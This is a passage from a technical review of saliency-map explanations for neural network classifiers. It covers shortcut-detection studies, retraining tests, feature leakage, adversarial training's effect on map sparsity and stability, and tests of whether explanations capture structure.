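With Gradient SHAP and ε-LRP, however, the logo's area now became less important when the logo was present, regardless of how the network was trained. Integrated Gradients gave the same result for the class-linked and balanced networks, but showed no visible shift for the others. Clark and colleagues infer that the maps from these three methods follow raw pixel values more than edges. With deconvolution and αβ-LRP, the logo still raised the importance of its area.

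Arithmetic explains much of the reversal. The logo changes a pixel's brightness from $x$ to $1-w(1-x)$, with $w$ between 0.2 and 0.4. With $w=0.2$, a pixel of brightness 0.4 becomes 0.88. If the gradient stayed the same, a method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value would more than double this pixel's score. Under the inverted encoding, the value falls from 0.6 to 0.12, so the score would fall to a fifth. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply by the pixel's value when the baseline is zero, and ε-LRP is closely related to gradient × input.

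As with the encodings that Kindermans and colleagues studied, the baseline has changed from a black picture to a white one. A pale logo differs little from white, so it should contribute little compared with a white picture. The maps can measure this contribution correctly and still mislead the user. A class-linked network relies on the logo, yet a user with this encoding and default settings would see less importance there than if the logo were absent. If the baseline were the same photograph without the logo, Integrated Gradients would credit only the logo's pixels, and their scores would sum to the logo's exact effect. However, a user would have to suspect the logo already to choose that baseline.

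A second study changed the lightness of whole pictures in a set of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks received hue, lightness and saturation as separate channels. In the class-linked version, half of the animal pictures were darker than normal and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter. In the balanced version, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter lighter. Networks trained on the class-linked version relied heavily on lightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 on class-linked pictures to 0.64 on balanced ones.

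Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network was trained. Multiplying by the input would again produce this pattern, because the average lightness was about one third in darkened pictures and two thirds in lightened ones. The fifth method, deconvolution, responded to the changes only for the class-linked networks, where it gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures. A shortcut detector should respond this way, but in the watermark study deconvolution was no better than the other methods at separating class-linked from balanced networks.

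### Removing pixels and retraining

Clark and colleagues did not test plain gradients or SmoothGrad. Both methods assume that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) examined this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*

They started from remove-and-retrain, a test Sara Hooker and others designed to address the deletion test's use of unnatural pictures. It removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test picture, then trains a new network on the altered training pictures. Because the new network learns from incomplete pictures, a fall in its accuracy can't come from unfamiliar gaps. Hooker and others found that several attribution methods, including plain gradients, did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random.

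Shah and colleagues compare the top of the ranking with the bottom. They train one network on pictures that keep only the highest-scoring $k$ per cent of pixels, and another on pictures that keep only the lowest-scoring $k$ per cent:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}_{\text{top }k}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom }k}$$

A good ranking gives a positive DiffROAR score, and a random one gives zero on average. The gradients of a simple fully connected network scored above zero on photographs of house numbers, but did no better than random on Fashion-MNIST. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ten broad ImageNet classes, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. With $k$ at 20, three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points.

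Discarding the sign was part of the problem here too. For $k$ below 50, a ResNet-18 did better when Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the gradient times the sign of the pixel's value instead of by the absolute gradient.

These results are stronger evidence about which pixels are informative than about which pixels the original network uses, because DiffROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks. Suppose the original network recognises gazelles only by their horns, and its map correctly highlights only the horns. If the legs identify gazelles equally well, a new network trained on the lowest-scoring pixels can use the legs instead, so DiffROAR will be near zero even though the map is perfectly faithful. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original. They cite evidence that networks with the same architecture tend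 to learn similar features, but the networks in that evidence were all given whole images.

The gaps can also carry information. If a map selects exactly the strokes of a digit, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of that digit, and a new network could learn to recognise the digit from the hole.

Without retraining, fully connected networks now passed, but ResNets still failed. Shah and colleagues suspect that incomplete pictures are more unfamiliar to some networks than to others, so they prefer to retrain. The tests with and without retraining also measure different things, so their results needn't agree.

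### Digits in two places

Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other always contains a square with two diagonals, which carries no information about the label. The digit is in the top block half of the time.

A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network each classified 99.99 per cent of test pictures correctly. Blacking out the uninformative block almost never changed the predicted class, yet each network's gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

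SmoothGrad did not help at smoothing scales of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, so the fine noise that averaging removes does not cause the uninformative block to appear in the maps. Integrated Gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation and occlusion also highlighted the block.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the changing position caused the problem, and tested this with a second dataset in which the digit is always in the top block. The gradient maps and those from the other methods now highlighted only the digit. Accuracy fell to about 55 per cent when the digits moved to the bottom, which showed that the networks had learned the position. The researchers call the original problem feature leakage, in which the map for one picture also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other pictures.

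A simplified dataset shows why this happens. A picture is a row of $d$ blocks, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1:

$$x=[\eta g_1,\;\dots,\;y\,u^*+\eta g_j,\;\dots,\;\eta g_d]$$

Here $u^*$ is a fixed pattern, the $g_i$ are random noise and $\eta$ is the noise strength. The signal is in block $j$, which is drawn at random from the first half of the blocks, so the second half never contains it.

In the simplest case, each picture has ten single-pixel blocks and no noise. One of the first five pixels is +1 or −1, and every other pixel is 0. A model that adds up the first five pixels always gets the label right. Its gradient is 1 for each of those five pixels, whichever one holds the signal, and 0 for the rest. A linear model has the same gradient for every picture, but a neural network's gradient can vary. Shah and colleagues therefore trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the same data,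 and these also gave equal weight to all five positions.

They also prove a general version for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer. When $\eta$ is below $1/(10d)$, some classifier achieves the largest possible margin between the classes and has a gradient of the same size in every block that could hold the signal and zero in the others. The theorem does not prove that training must find this classifier, so the experiment with real networks matters.

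In the ten-pixel example, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity. If the third pixel is +1, changing the first from 0 to −1 lowers the model's output from 1 to 0. Gradient × input correctly gives the third pixel a contribution of 1 and the others 0. So the leakage in this example comes from using sensitivities to answer a question about contributions. Shah and colleagues accept that it seems natural for gradients to reflect changes that could have happened, but they object that a user will read the highlighted square as part of the evidence for this picture's label.

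Real BlockMNIST pictures are harder because the uninformative block isn't empty, which may be why contribution methods failed there too. But blacking out that block showed only that it doesn't decide the class. The block could still change the score, and when a network separates 0 from 1 easily, the score can change a lot without changing the answer. The occlusion maps suggest that this happens, since occlusion directly records how the output changes when a patch covers part of the picture. Perhaps a square with one side hidden looks more like a digit. The maps fail to isolate the informative block, but they may be more accurate about the score than they seem.

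Shah and colleagues also ruled out the alternative explanation that the maps contain leftovers from the network's random starting weights. The gradients after training were at least ten times as large as the gradients before training, and the two were uncorrelated.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

A known-answer test can also copy the situation of an engineer deciding whether to trust a network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They gave some networks a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

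They checked that each network used its shortcut. They took pictures that the network did not assign to the shortcut's class, added the shortcut, and measured the share that moved to that class, which they called the "spurious score". They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut. This is a stronger check than the fall in AUC in the watermark study, because it directly measures the effect of adding the shortcut.

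The researchers then compared maps with SSIM, using three measures:

- Known-shortcut detection compares the shortcut network's map of a picture containing the shortcut with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the shortcut network's map with a normal network's map, on pictures without the shortcut. A high value is bad, because nothing in the maps would warn a user who doesn't know about the shortcut.
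- False alarm compares the two networks' maps on pictures that contain the shortcut. A high value is bad, because the normal network then appears to rely on the shortcut too.

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal map of the shortcut. The table shows the results for bone age and the hospital tag.

| Method | Known shortcut | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, ideal map |
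|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlight the tag when a network relies on it, but they also highlight it considerably when the network doesn't. For dog breeds, the normal network's plain gradient maps resembled the ideal shortcut map slightly more (0.76) than the shortcut network's did (0.71). This agrees with Clark and colleagues' conclusion that a conspicuous object attracts high scores whether or not it is a shortcut. Here, the researchers had established that adding the object rarely made the normal network switch its decision to the shortcut's class.

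Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the methods can't reveal an unknown shortcut, but except for guided backpropagation, the values don't support this well. By the paper's own rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, and the values for the other three methods lie between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks. The maps of the two networks did differ, but they might also have differed between two normal networks, as Woerl and colleagues found for ordinary retraining. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether the shortcut caused the difference. Even if it did, an engineer usually has no normal network to compare with.

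Every method did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur. A map can highlight a tag because the tag is in one part of the image. But blur affects the whole background, so highlighting the background doesn't show whether the network used the blur, the grass or the sofa.

The study's most direct evidence about unknown shortcuts comes from an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They saw a dog-breed network's predictions, in most cases with explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for use. Researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts.

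| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The table gives median ratings. TCAV measures how much a network's output depends on a user-named concept, such as "stripes". Only the group given both TCAV and a warning rejected the shortcut network, with a median rating of 2. Without a warning, SmoothGrad lowered the shortcut network's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal network's at 4. But a rating of 3 means undecided, and a hospital would need a clearer answer.

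Adebayo and colleagues recommend that anyone who suspects a visible shortcut compute saliency maps on pictures that contain it, for the class it points to. The false-alarm results are a reason to test the shortcut directly as well. An engineer who suspects a tag can paste it onto other pictures and count how often the prediction changes, as the spurious score does. This tests whether the model relies on the tag and doesn't require a saliency map. Maps would be most useful for suggesting shortcuts that nobody had thought of, but the evidence for them is weakest on that task.

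### Predictive inputs among noise

Saliency maps do much better in *ChaosMining* (2024), a set of tests in which a few predictive inputs are mixed with many irrelevant ones. The simplest tests use 15 mathematical formulas, each with one to ten inputs. In the standard version, the researchers add 100 irrelevant inputs, drawn independently from the same distribution as the predictive ones. They train a fully connected network to predict the formula's value and check how many of the predictive inputs are at the top of each map.

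Plain gradients found the informative inputs better than Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation (which removes one input at a time) in nearly every variation of the network and the data. They were also the most consistent from one sample to the next. All four methods improved as the network's predictions did. These results are good evidence that large gradients can identify informative inputs, because a random ranking would seldom find one informative input among 100 others.

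The gradients were less successful at giving exact values. When the researchers compared each method's scores with the true values derived from the formulas, Integrated Gradients was the most accurate and plain gradients were the least. A map can therefore rank the predictive inputs first and still show poorly how much each one matters.

The image tests paste a small CIFAR-10 photograph onto a background 49 times its size, which is either random noise or a photograph of flowers. The small photograph determines the label and is placed either in the centre or at random. The researchers blurred each map, drew a rectangle around its highest-scoring pixels, and measured how well the rectangle matched the small photograph. Plain gradients again generally did best, though this result applies to gradient maps that have been blurred. Both the networks and the maps did better with flowers than with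 noise, and when the small photograph stayed in the centre.

Feature ablation beat plain gradients when the images had a small photograph centred on a flower background. It had an advantage there because it removed squares from a 7 × 7 grid, and the middle square exactly matched the photograph's position and size.

In ChaosMining, the researchers also used saliency maps to select inputs for a practical task, predicting customer satisfaction. They trained a network on 369 inputs, dropped those with the lowest scores, and retrained, repeating this until few were left. With Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or feature ablation, the predictions were more accurate than when the same procedure used standard statistical models. Some of that gain came from the neural network itself. When the researchers trained a neural network on inputs selected with the statistical models, those from a decision tree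 did about as well as those from the maps, and better when very few were left.

### Why the tests disagree

In ChaosMining's formulas, predictive and irrelevant inputs have the same range and distribution, so multiplying by the input favors neither, and there are no edges. The watermark, by contrast, was brighter and sharper than its surroundings. Clark and colleagues suggest that lesions and cancer cells also often stand out, so a saliency map of a medical image could look correct only because it highlights whatever is prominent. They call for tests in which the informative features blend into the background.

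The position of the informative features also differs. Each predictive input in a formula always has the same place in the list, like the digit that is always in the top block, so leakage can't arise. When the informative feature does move, as in half of ChaosMining's image tests, the maps get worse, as Shah and colleagues would predict.

The irrelevant inputs in the formulas are also independent of the predictive ones, so using them as suppressors would not improve the network's predictions. They are present throughout training, so the network can learn to ignore them. The logo, by contrast, overlapped the rest of the picture and was new to a third of the networks.

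Even with identical data, the studies could reach opposite conclusions, because ChaosMining compares inputs within one network, while the watermark study compares the same pixels across networks that differ in whether those pixels are informative. If Clark and colleagues had examined only the class-linked networks, the maps would have seemed to work, since the logo was informative and its pixels scored almost twice the average under most methods. The failure appeared only when they ran the same pictures through networks for which the logo was uninformative.

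Which result applies depends on the data. A bank that predicts customer satisfaction from a table of rescaled numbers, with each variable always in the same column, has a problem much like ChaosMining's formulas. A chest X-ray is more like the data in the other tests, because a tube stands out sharply from its surroundings and a tumour can appear in many places.

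## Does training a more robust model give more reliable maps?

SmoothGrad and similar remedies clean up the saliency map and leave the network as it is. Adversarial training changes the network. During training, an adversary looks for the small change to each picture that raises the network's error most, and the network learns from the altered picture:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

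Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ is the loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions), and the budget $\epsilon$ is the most any pixel value may change. The adversary usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps to raise the loss and, after each step, limits every pixel's accumulated change to $\epsilon$.

### Why the gradient shrinks

When the budget is small, moving one pixel by $\epsilon$ in its worse direction raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the size of that pixel's derivative. Adding up all the pixels gives

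$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1,$$

where the last term contains the sum of the absolute derivatives. The network therefore pays for every large derivative near a training picture, and keeps only those that earn their cost by improving its predictions.

At $x_2=0$, an adversary that can move each input by 0.01 can raise the output of the earlier function, $x_1+0.05\sin(40x_2)$, by about 0.03, and two thirds of that increase comes from the ripple. If the ripple doesn't help predict the label, adversarial training will tend to remove it, and the gradient map becomes (1, 0) everywhere. SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ gives almost the same map without removing the ripple from the model.

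Penalising the sum of absolute derivatives also favours sparse maps, in which a few pixels have most of the importance. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.42, so the sparse one is penalised less. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) formalises this intuition for a close variant of adversarial training. It proves that networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs tend towards a classifier with the smallest combination of average absolute gradient and complexity among those with the lowest possible error. The result holds as the data and the network grow and the perturbation budget shrinks at suitable rates.

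The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but Lunk and colleagues found the same effect in ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The number of derivatives below a fixed threshold rose, but this is weak evidence because it would also rise if every derivative shrank by the same factor. Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall scale, also rose. Training against an adversary limited by the Euclidean length of the whole change did not raise Hoyer sparsity, as one would expect if the sum of absolute derivatives is responsible.

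### Steadier maps under noise

Bansal and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to their ImageNet photographs and compared each network's gradient maps before and after. The average rank correlation was about 36 times as high for robust networks as for ordinary ones. The ratio is this large partly because the ordinary networks' average was close to zero. It must have been below about 0.03, since a rank correlation can't exceed 1, so the noise left almost nothing of the pixel ranking. The robust networks also did better on the two other similarity measures. The robust networks' SmoothGrad maps were nearly identical whether Bansal and colleagues averaged the gradients from 50 noisy copies or 800, because gradients that vary little from copy to copy leave little random error in the average.

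A small gradient isn't always a steady one, since it can still change direction quickly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for the one-layer model $g(w^\top x)$. They prove that the gradient map changes by at most

$$\sup_z|g''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

between two inputs $x$ and $x'$. Halving the weights cuts this limit to a quarter. But the map itself shrinks to about half, so relative to the map's size the limit only halves, and the curvature $g''$ still matters.

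### Adding feature-map smoothing

To reduce the curvature of a deep network, Bhusal and colleagues add a smoothing block after its first block of layers. A fixed filter blurs each feature map $A$, a learned $1\times1$ convolution mixes the blurred maps, and the block adds the result to the original:

$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A)=A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G_\sigma(A))$$

The unblurred $A$ also passes through the block, so fine detail can still reach the output. The block makes it easier for the network to use coarse patterns, but doesn't force it to use them.

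They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the block. The table lists the results in that order. The map results are for plain gradient maps of 1,000 test pictures per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. The accuracy figures are not limited to those pictures.

| Measure | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
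| Output-side instability (lower is better) | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| Accuracy, % | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 |
| Accuracy under attack, % | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 |

Sparsity here is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels score the same and close to 1 if a single pixel has all the importance. Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, a deletion test that fills removed pixels with noisy estimates from their neighbours rather than with black. Adversarial training raised the ROAD score from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed it on the other two datasets. Adding the smoothing block then raised it from 0.13 to 0.19 on Imagenette and by no more than 0.02 elsewhere. They also measured input-side stability, which is the SSIM between maps before and after adding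 noise that left the prediction unchanged. Adversarial training improved it on all three datasets, and the smoothing block improved it further.

Output-side instability got worse with adversarial training. It divides the relative change in the map $M$ by the change in the vector of class scores $z$, and takes the largest ratio among nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{M(x)-M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

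Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves one kind of stability but worsens another. But the formula may make robust networks' maps look less stable than they are. It divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. A robust network's class scores change less under a given disturbance, so the ratio is larger even if the map changes no more than before. The formula also puts sparse maps at a disadvantage, because a pixel whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that goes from 1 to 2.

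The evidence for the smoothing block is weaker than it appears from the table. Even with the block, output-side instability was higher than in the ordinary network on every dataset. Bhusal and colleagues also tried a filter that takes a plain mean over 3 × 3 cells. This is almost the same as their Gaussian filter, which also covers 3 × 3 cells but by their formula has a standard deviation of more than four cells, so its nine weights are nearly equal. Yet for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, instability was 8.56 with the Gaussian filter, 10.18 with the mean filter and 9.19 with neither. The difference between the two nearly identical filtered networks probably comes from chance in training, and it is larger than the gain from smoothing.

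### Trust from 65 participants

Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students, all with at least a year's experience in computer vision, plain gradient maps for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The students didn't know which network each map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the map sufficed for understanding the decision and how much they trusted the classification, given the map.

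| Rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58 per cent of participants found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, 27 per cent the adversarially trained network's and 15 per cent the ordinary network's. Some said the ordinary network's maps were too noisy and the adversarially trained network's maps missed structure around the object.

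The study is good evidence that people prefer these maps, but it doesn't show that they understand the networks better, since it didn't ask them to predict what a network would do or to spot a wrong decision. On both datasets, the two networks people trusted more were also about 10 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures. To test whether that trust is justified, a study would include wrong predictions and check whether people rate them lower.

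### Are the maps more correct?

The best evidence that robust training gives more reliable maps comes from BlockMNIST. Shah and colleagues found that the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the uninformative square, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Robust networks also did better on DiffROAR, which retrains networks on the highest- and lowest-scoring pixels. Their DiffROAR scores were positive on all four datasets and rose with larger perturbation budgets during training.

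Shah and colleagues leave it to future work to explain how robustness prevents leakage, but their ten-pixel data suggest one way. An ordinary model adds up the first five pixels, one of which is +1 or −1 while the others are 0, so its gradient is 1 for all five. An adversary with a budget of 0.35 can shift this sum by 1.75 and reverse the answer. A model that ignores small values withstands the attack:

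$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-0.35)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i-0.35)\big]$$

If the third pixel is +1, the output is 0.65, and the adversary can lower it no further than 0.30. The gradient is 1 for the third pixel and 0 for the others. Shah and colleagues trained networks with this budget and found maps like this.

The robust model's map is cleaner because small changes to the empty pixels no longer affect the model's output, though large ones still do. Setting the first pixel to −1 reduces either model's output to 0, but only the ordinary model's gradient map gives any sign of this. So the robust model's map picks out the evidence in this picture better, but both maps correctly show how sensitive their models are to small changes.

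Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more general explanation of why the gradients of robust networks look meaningful to people. Realistic pictures lie on the data manifold, a thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Changing a picture can move it along the manifold to another realistic picture, or off the manifold to an unrealistic one.

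Suppose two neighbouring pixels in real pictures always equal each other and the label. The models $3x_1-2x_2$ and $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ then make identical predictions on real data, so they have the same ordinary training loss. About 96 per cent of the first model's squared gradient lies in the direction $(1,-1)$, in which real data never vary, while none of the second model's does. Adding a penalty on the squared gradient favours the second model, because removing the off-manifold part of the gradient does not reduce accuracy.

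Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for small noise, a network's gradient lies along the manifold exactly when the network is robust to off-manifold changes. To test whether this explains human-looking gradients, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training and compared the gradients with the direction in which an image generator would change the picture to make it more typical. At first, stronger training reduced only the networks' sensitivity to off-manifold changes, and the gradients matched that direction more closely. Past a certain point, the networks also became insensitive to realistic changes, and both the match and the accuracy fell.

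This resemblance measures how natural a gradient looks, which is different from faithfulness. Srinivas and colleagues connect the two by dividing a picture into a signal, such as the cat, and a distractor, such as a background unrelated to the label. They state that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on the distractor. The suppressor example contradicts the general form of this claim, because the best model there is $x_1-x_2$ even though $x_2$ is unrelated to the label. The claim holds if the distractor is also independent of the signal. They acknowledge that the background often predicts the class in large datasets, which makes it part of the signal. A watermark that appears mostly on dogs would also be part of the signal.

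Other evidence favours robust networks, with similar limits. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023) created artificial brain scans in which some active regions belong to one class, some to two and some to all three. Adversarial training brought the maps closer to the regions that distinguish the classes, without making the predictions noticeably worse. The comparison shows that the maps found informative regions, but a network may not use all of them.

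In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) outlined the object by hand in 1,200 photographs. With five of six attribution methods, PGD-trained networks had a higher ratio of object importance to background importance. The researchers mention that an earlier study by Mazda Moayeri and others found robust networks more sensitive to backgrounds, but criticize it for giving no uncertainty estimates.

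### A different network, at a price

A robust network's map explains only that network's decisions. Santos and colleagues found that the maps of adversarially trained networks did not correlate strongly with those of ordinary networks on the same pictures, whichever attribution method they used. A hospital that runs an ordinary classifier therefore can't use clean maps from a robust copy to explain the classifier's decisions to doctors. It would have to use the robust network for the decisions too.

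Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate. In the experiments of Bhusal and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by 25 on Imagenette, where adding the smoothing block reduced it by another 4. The loss depends on the perturbation budget. Lunk and colleagues found that small budgets kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training and still made the gradients sparser, so someone who wants cleaner maps may not need full robustness.

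Training also takes longer, because each PGD step needs its own gradient computation. Bhusal and colleagues used 40 steps on the two smaller datasets and 20 on Imagenette. With 40 steps, each weight update takes about 41 gradient computations instead of one. But once the network is trained, a gradient map needs only one computation per picture, whereas SmoothGrad needs about 50.

### A watermark that small changes cannot remove

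Adversarial training removes the network's reliance on features that small changes can destroy. A shortcut can easily survive this. Suppose a network has to tell dogs from cats and can use two features:

- A fine fur texture has an average strength of +0.02 in dogs and −0.02 in cats. In 5 per cent of pictures it is the wrong way round.
- A watermark of 400 pixels makes each of those pixels 0.4 brighter. It appears on 90 per cent of the dogs and 10 per cent of the cats.

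An ordinary network can classify images by fur texture and be right 95 per cent of the time. If an adversary can change each pixel by up to 0.03, it can turn a texture of +0.02 into −0.01, so a network that relies on the fur is always wrong under attack. But the adversary can only dim the watermark from 0.4 to 0.37, or add a false watermark of brightness 0.03. A network that detects the watermark with a brightness threshold of 0.2 is therefore still right 90 per cent of the time. No network can do better against this adversary, so adversarial training selects a network that relies on the watermark.

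If the score is the average added brightness over the watermark minus 0.2, the gradient is 1/400 for each watermark pixel and 0 for all others. This map is sparse, doesn't change under noise, and describes the network correctly. But the network's accuracy falls to 50 per cent on pictures from a photographer who watermarks half the dogs and half the cats, while the ordinary network still gets 95 per cent.

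It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied linear regression on data with core and spurious features. When the adversary had a separate limit on the change to each input, as here, adversarial training increased reliance on the spurious features only if their scale was larger than that of the core features. With two other kinds of limit, both on the total size of the change, it increased this reliance in general. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial training with per-input limits can even reduce the reliance when the spurious features predict the label only moderately well.

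The scale condition is a reason for caution with chest X-rays. A small change to the image can't hide the strong outline of a tube, but it may hide the faint shadow of an early tumour.

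## What evidence supports the claim that an explanation tracks structure?

Since a network that relies on a watermark can have a steady and accurate saliency map, the gazelle argument needs more than a steady map. It combines three claims:

- Stability: the map hardly changes when someone adds noise to the photograph.
- Reliance: the classifier's output depends on the horns and the outline.
- Structure: the classifier uses their shape, and not their brightness, edge strength or texture.

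A saliency map can be stable under noise even if the model doesn't rely on the part of the input it highlights, and a model can rely on that part for its superficial features rather than its structure. Stability, reliance and use of structure therefore need separate tests. A stability test compares saliency maps made with and without noise. A reliance test changes the highlighted part and checks whether the model's prediction changes. A structure test also compares predictions, but it changes only one property of the highlighted part and keeps the others fixed.

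### Two models with the same map

A saliency map can show where a model's evidence is, but not which property of the input at that place the model uses.

Suppose a recording contains an upward and a downward pulse, one in the middle of its first half and the other in the middle of its second half. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the signal's values at these two places. One model uses the order of the pulses and another uses their heights:

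$$f=x_1-x_2,\qquad g=|x_1|+|x_2|$$

The order model's output $f$ is positive when the upward pulse comes first. The height model's output $g$ is the same in either order.

An upward pulse of height 1 followed by a downward pulse of height 1 gives the input $(1,-1)$. Both models output 2 and have the gradient $(1,-1)$ there. Gradient × input gives $(1,1)$ for both, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Occlusion also gives $(1,1)$, since setting either pulse to zero lowers each model's output by 1. With a smoothing scale of 0.2, the two SmoothGrad maps differ by less than one part in a million.

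In absolute value, the two models' gradient maps are the same for practically every recording, however noisy, so no stability test on these maps can distinguish the models.

The same problem arises with real recordings. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) applied a version of LRP to LaBraM, a network for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. LaBraM is a foundation model, meaning its developers trained it on a large general collection of recordings so that others could adapt it to specific tasks.

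They first ran a test with a known answer. The heart's electrical field reaches the scalp, so they trained the network to detect heartbeats from EEG. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was about 75 per cent. Apart from sign reversals, the maps from different training runs agreed and concentrated on the electrode nearest the heart, as expected.

The next task was to predict whether people in virtual reality felt high or low arousal. The maps repeatedly highlighted electrodes over the part of the brain that controls movement. But participants reported their arousal by moving a thumb, so the network could have detected either that movement or a readiness to move that comes with arousal. The maps would highlight the same electrodes in both cases.

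A second task helped to separate these explanations. Participants used the same thumb movement to rate how pleasant they felt, but the maps for that task did not highlight the central electrodes. This makes thumb movement a less likely explanation, although people might move their thumbs differently when they report arousal. Balanced accuracy was only about 55 per cent on both tasks, so neither network had learned much. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis for future studies, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

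*MorphoSHAP* (2026) offers a partial remedy for images by scoring whole shapes instead of pixels. One of its tests uses German traffic signs, whose shapes are fixed by law. A score for "triangle" is easier to interpret than a patch of bright pixels. However, its part classifier was 99.6 per cent accurate on clean, isolated parts but only 77.9 per cent accurate on parts extracted by the full procedure. Covering a red triangle also removes its colour as well as its shape, so a high score shows that the model depends on the sign, but not necessarily on its shape.

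### Changing order and height separately

Suppose in the training data, recordings with the upward pulse first have pulses of height 1, and recordings with the downward pulse first have pulses of height 0.5. The order model outputs "upward first" when $f>0$, and the height model does so when $g>1.5$. Both models classify every training recording correctly, so a test set collected the same way can't distinguish them.

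Altered recordings can provide evidence that an explanation tracks structure. Some versions should keep the order of the pulses and change their heights or add noise. Others should change the order and keep the power spectrum, which gives the strength of every frequency in the recording. One way to make the second kind is to swap the two halves of each recording, which exchanges the pulses but keeps their heights and shapes. Another is to randomise the phases, which are the positions of the waves that make up the signal.

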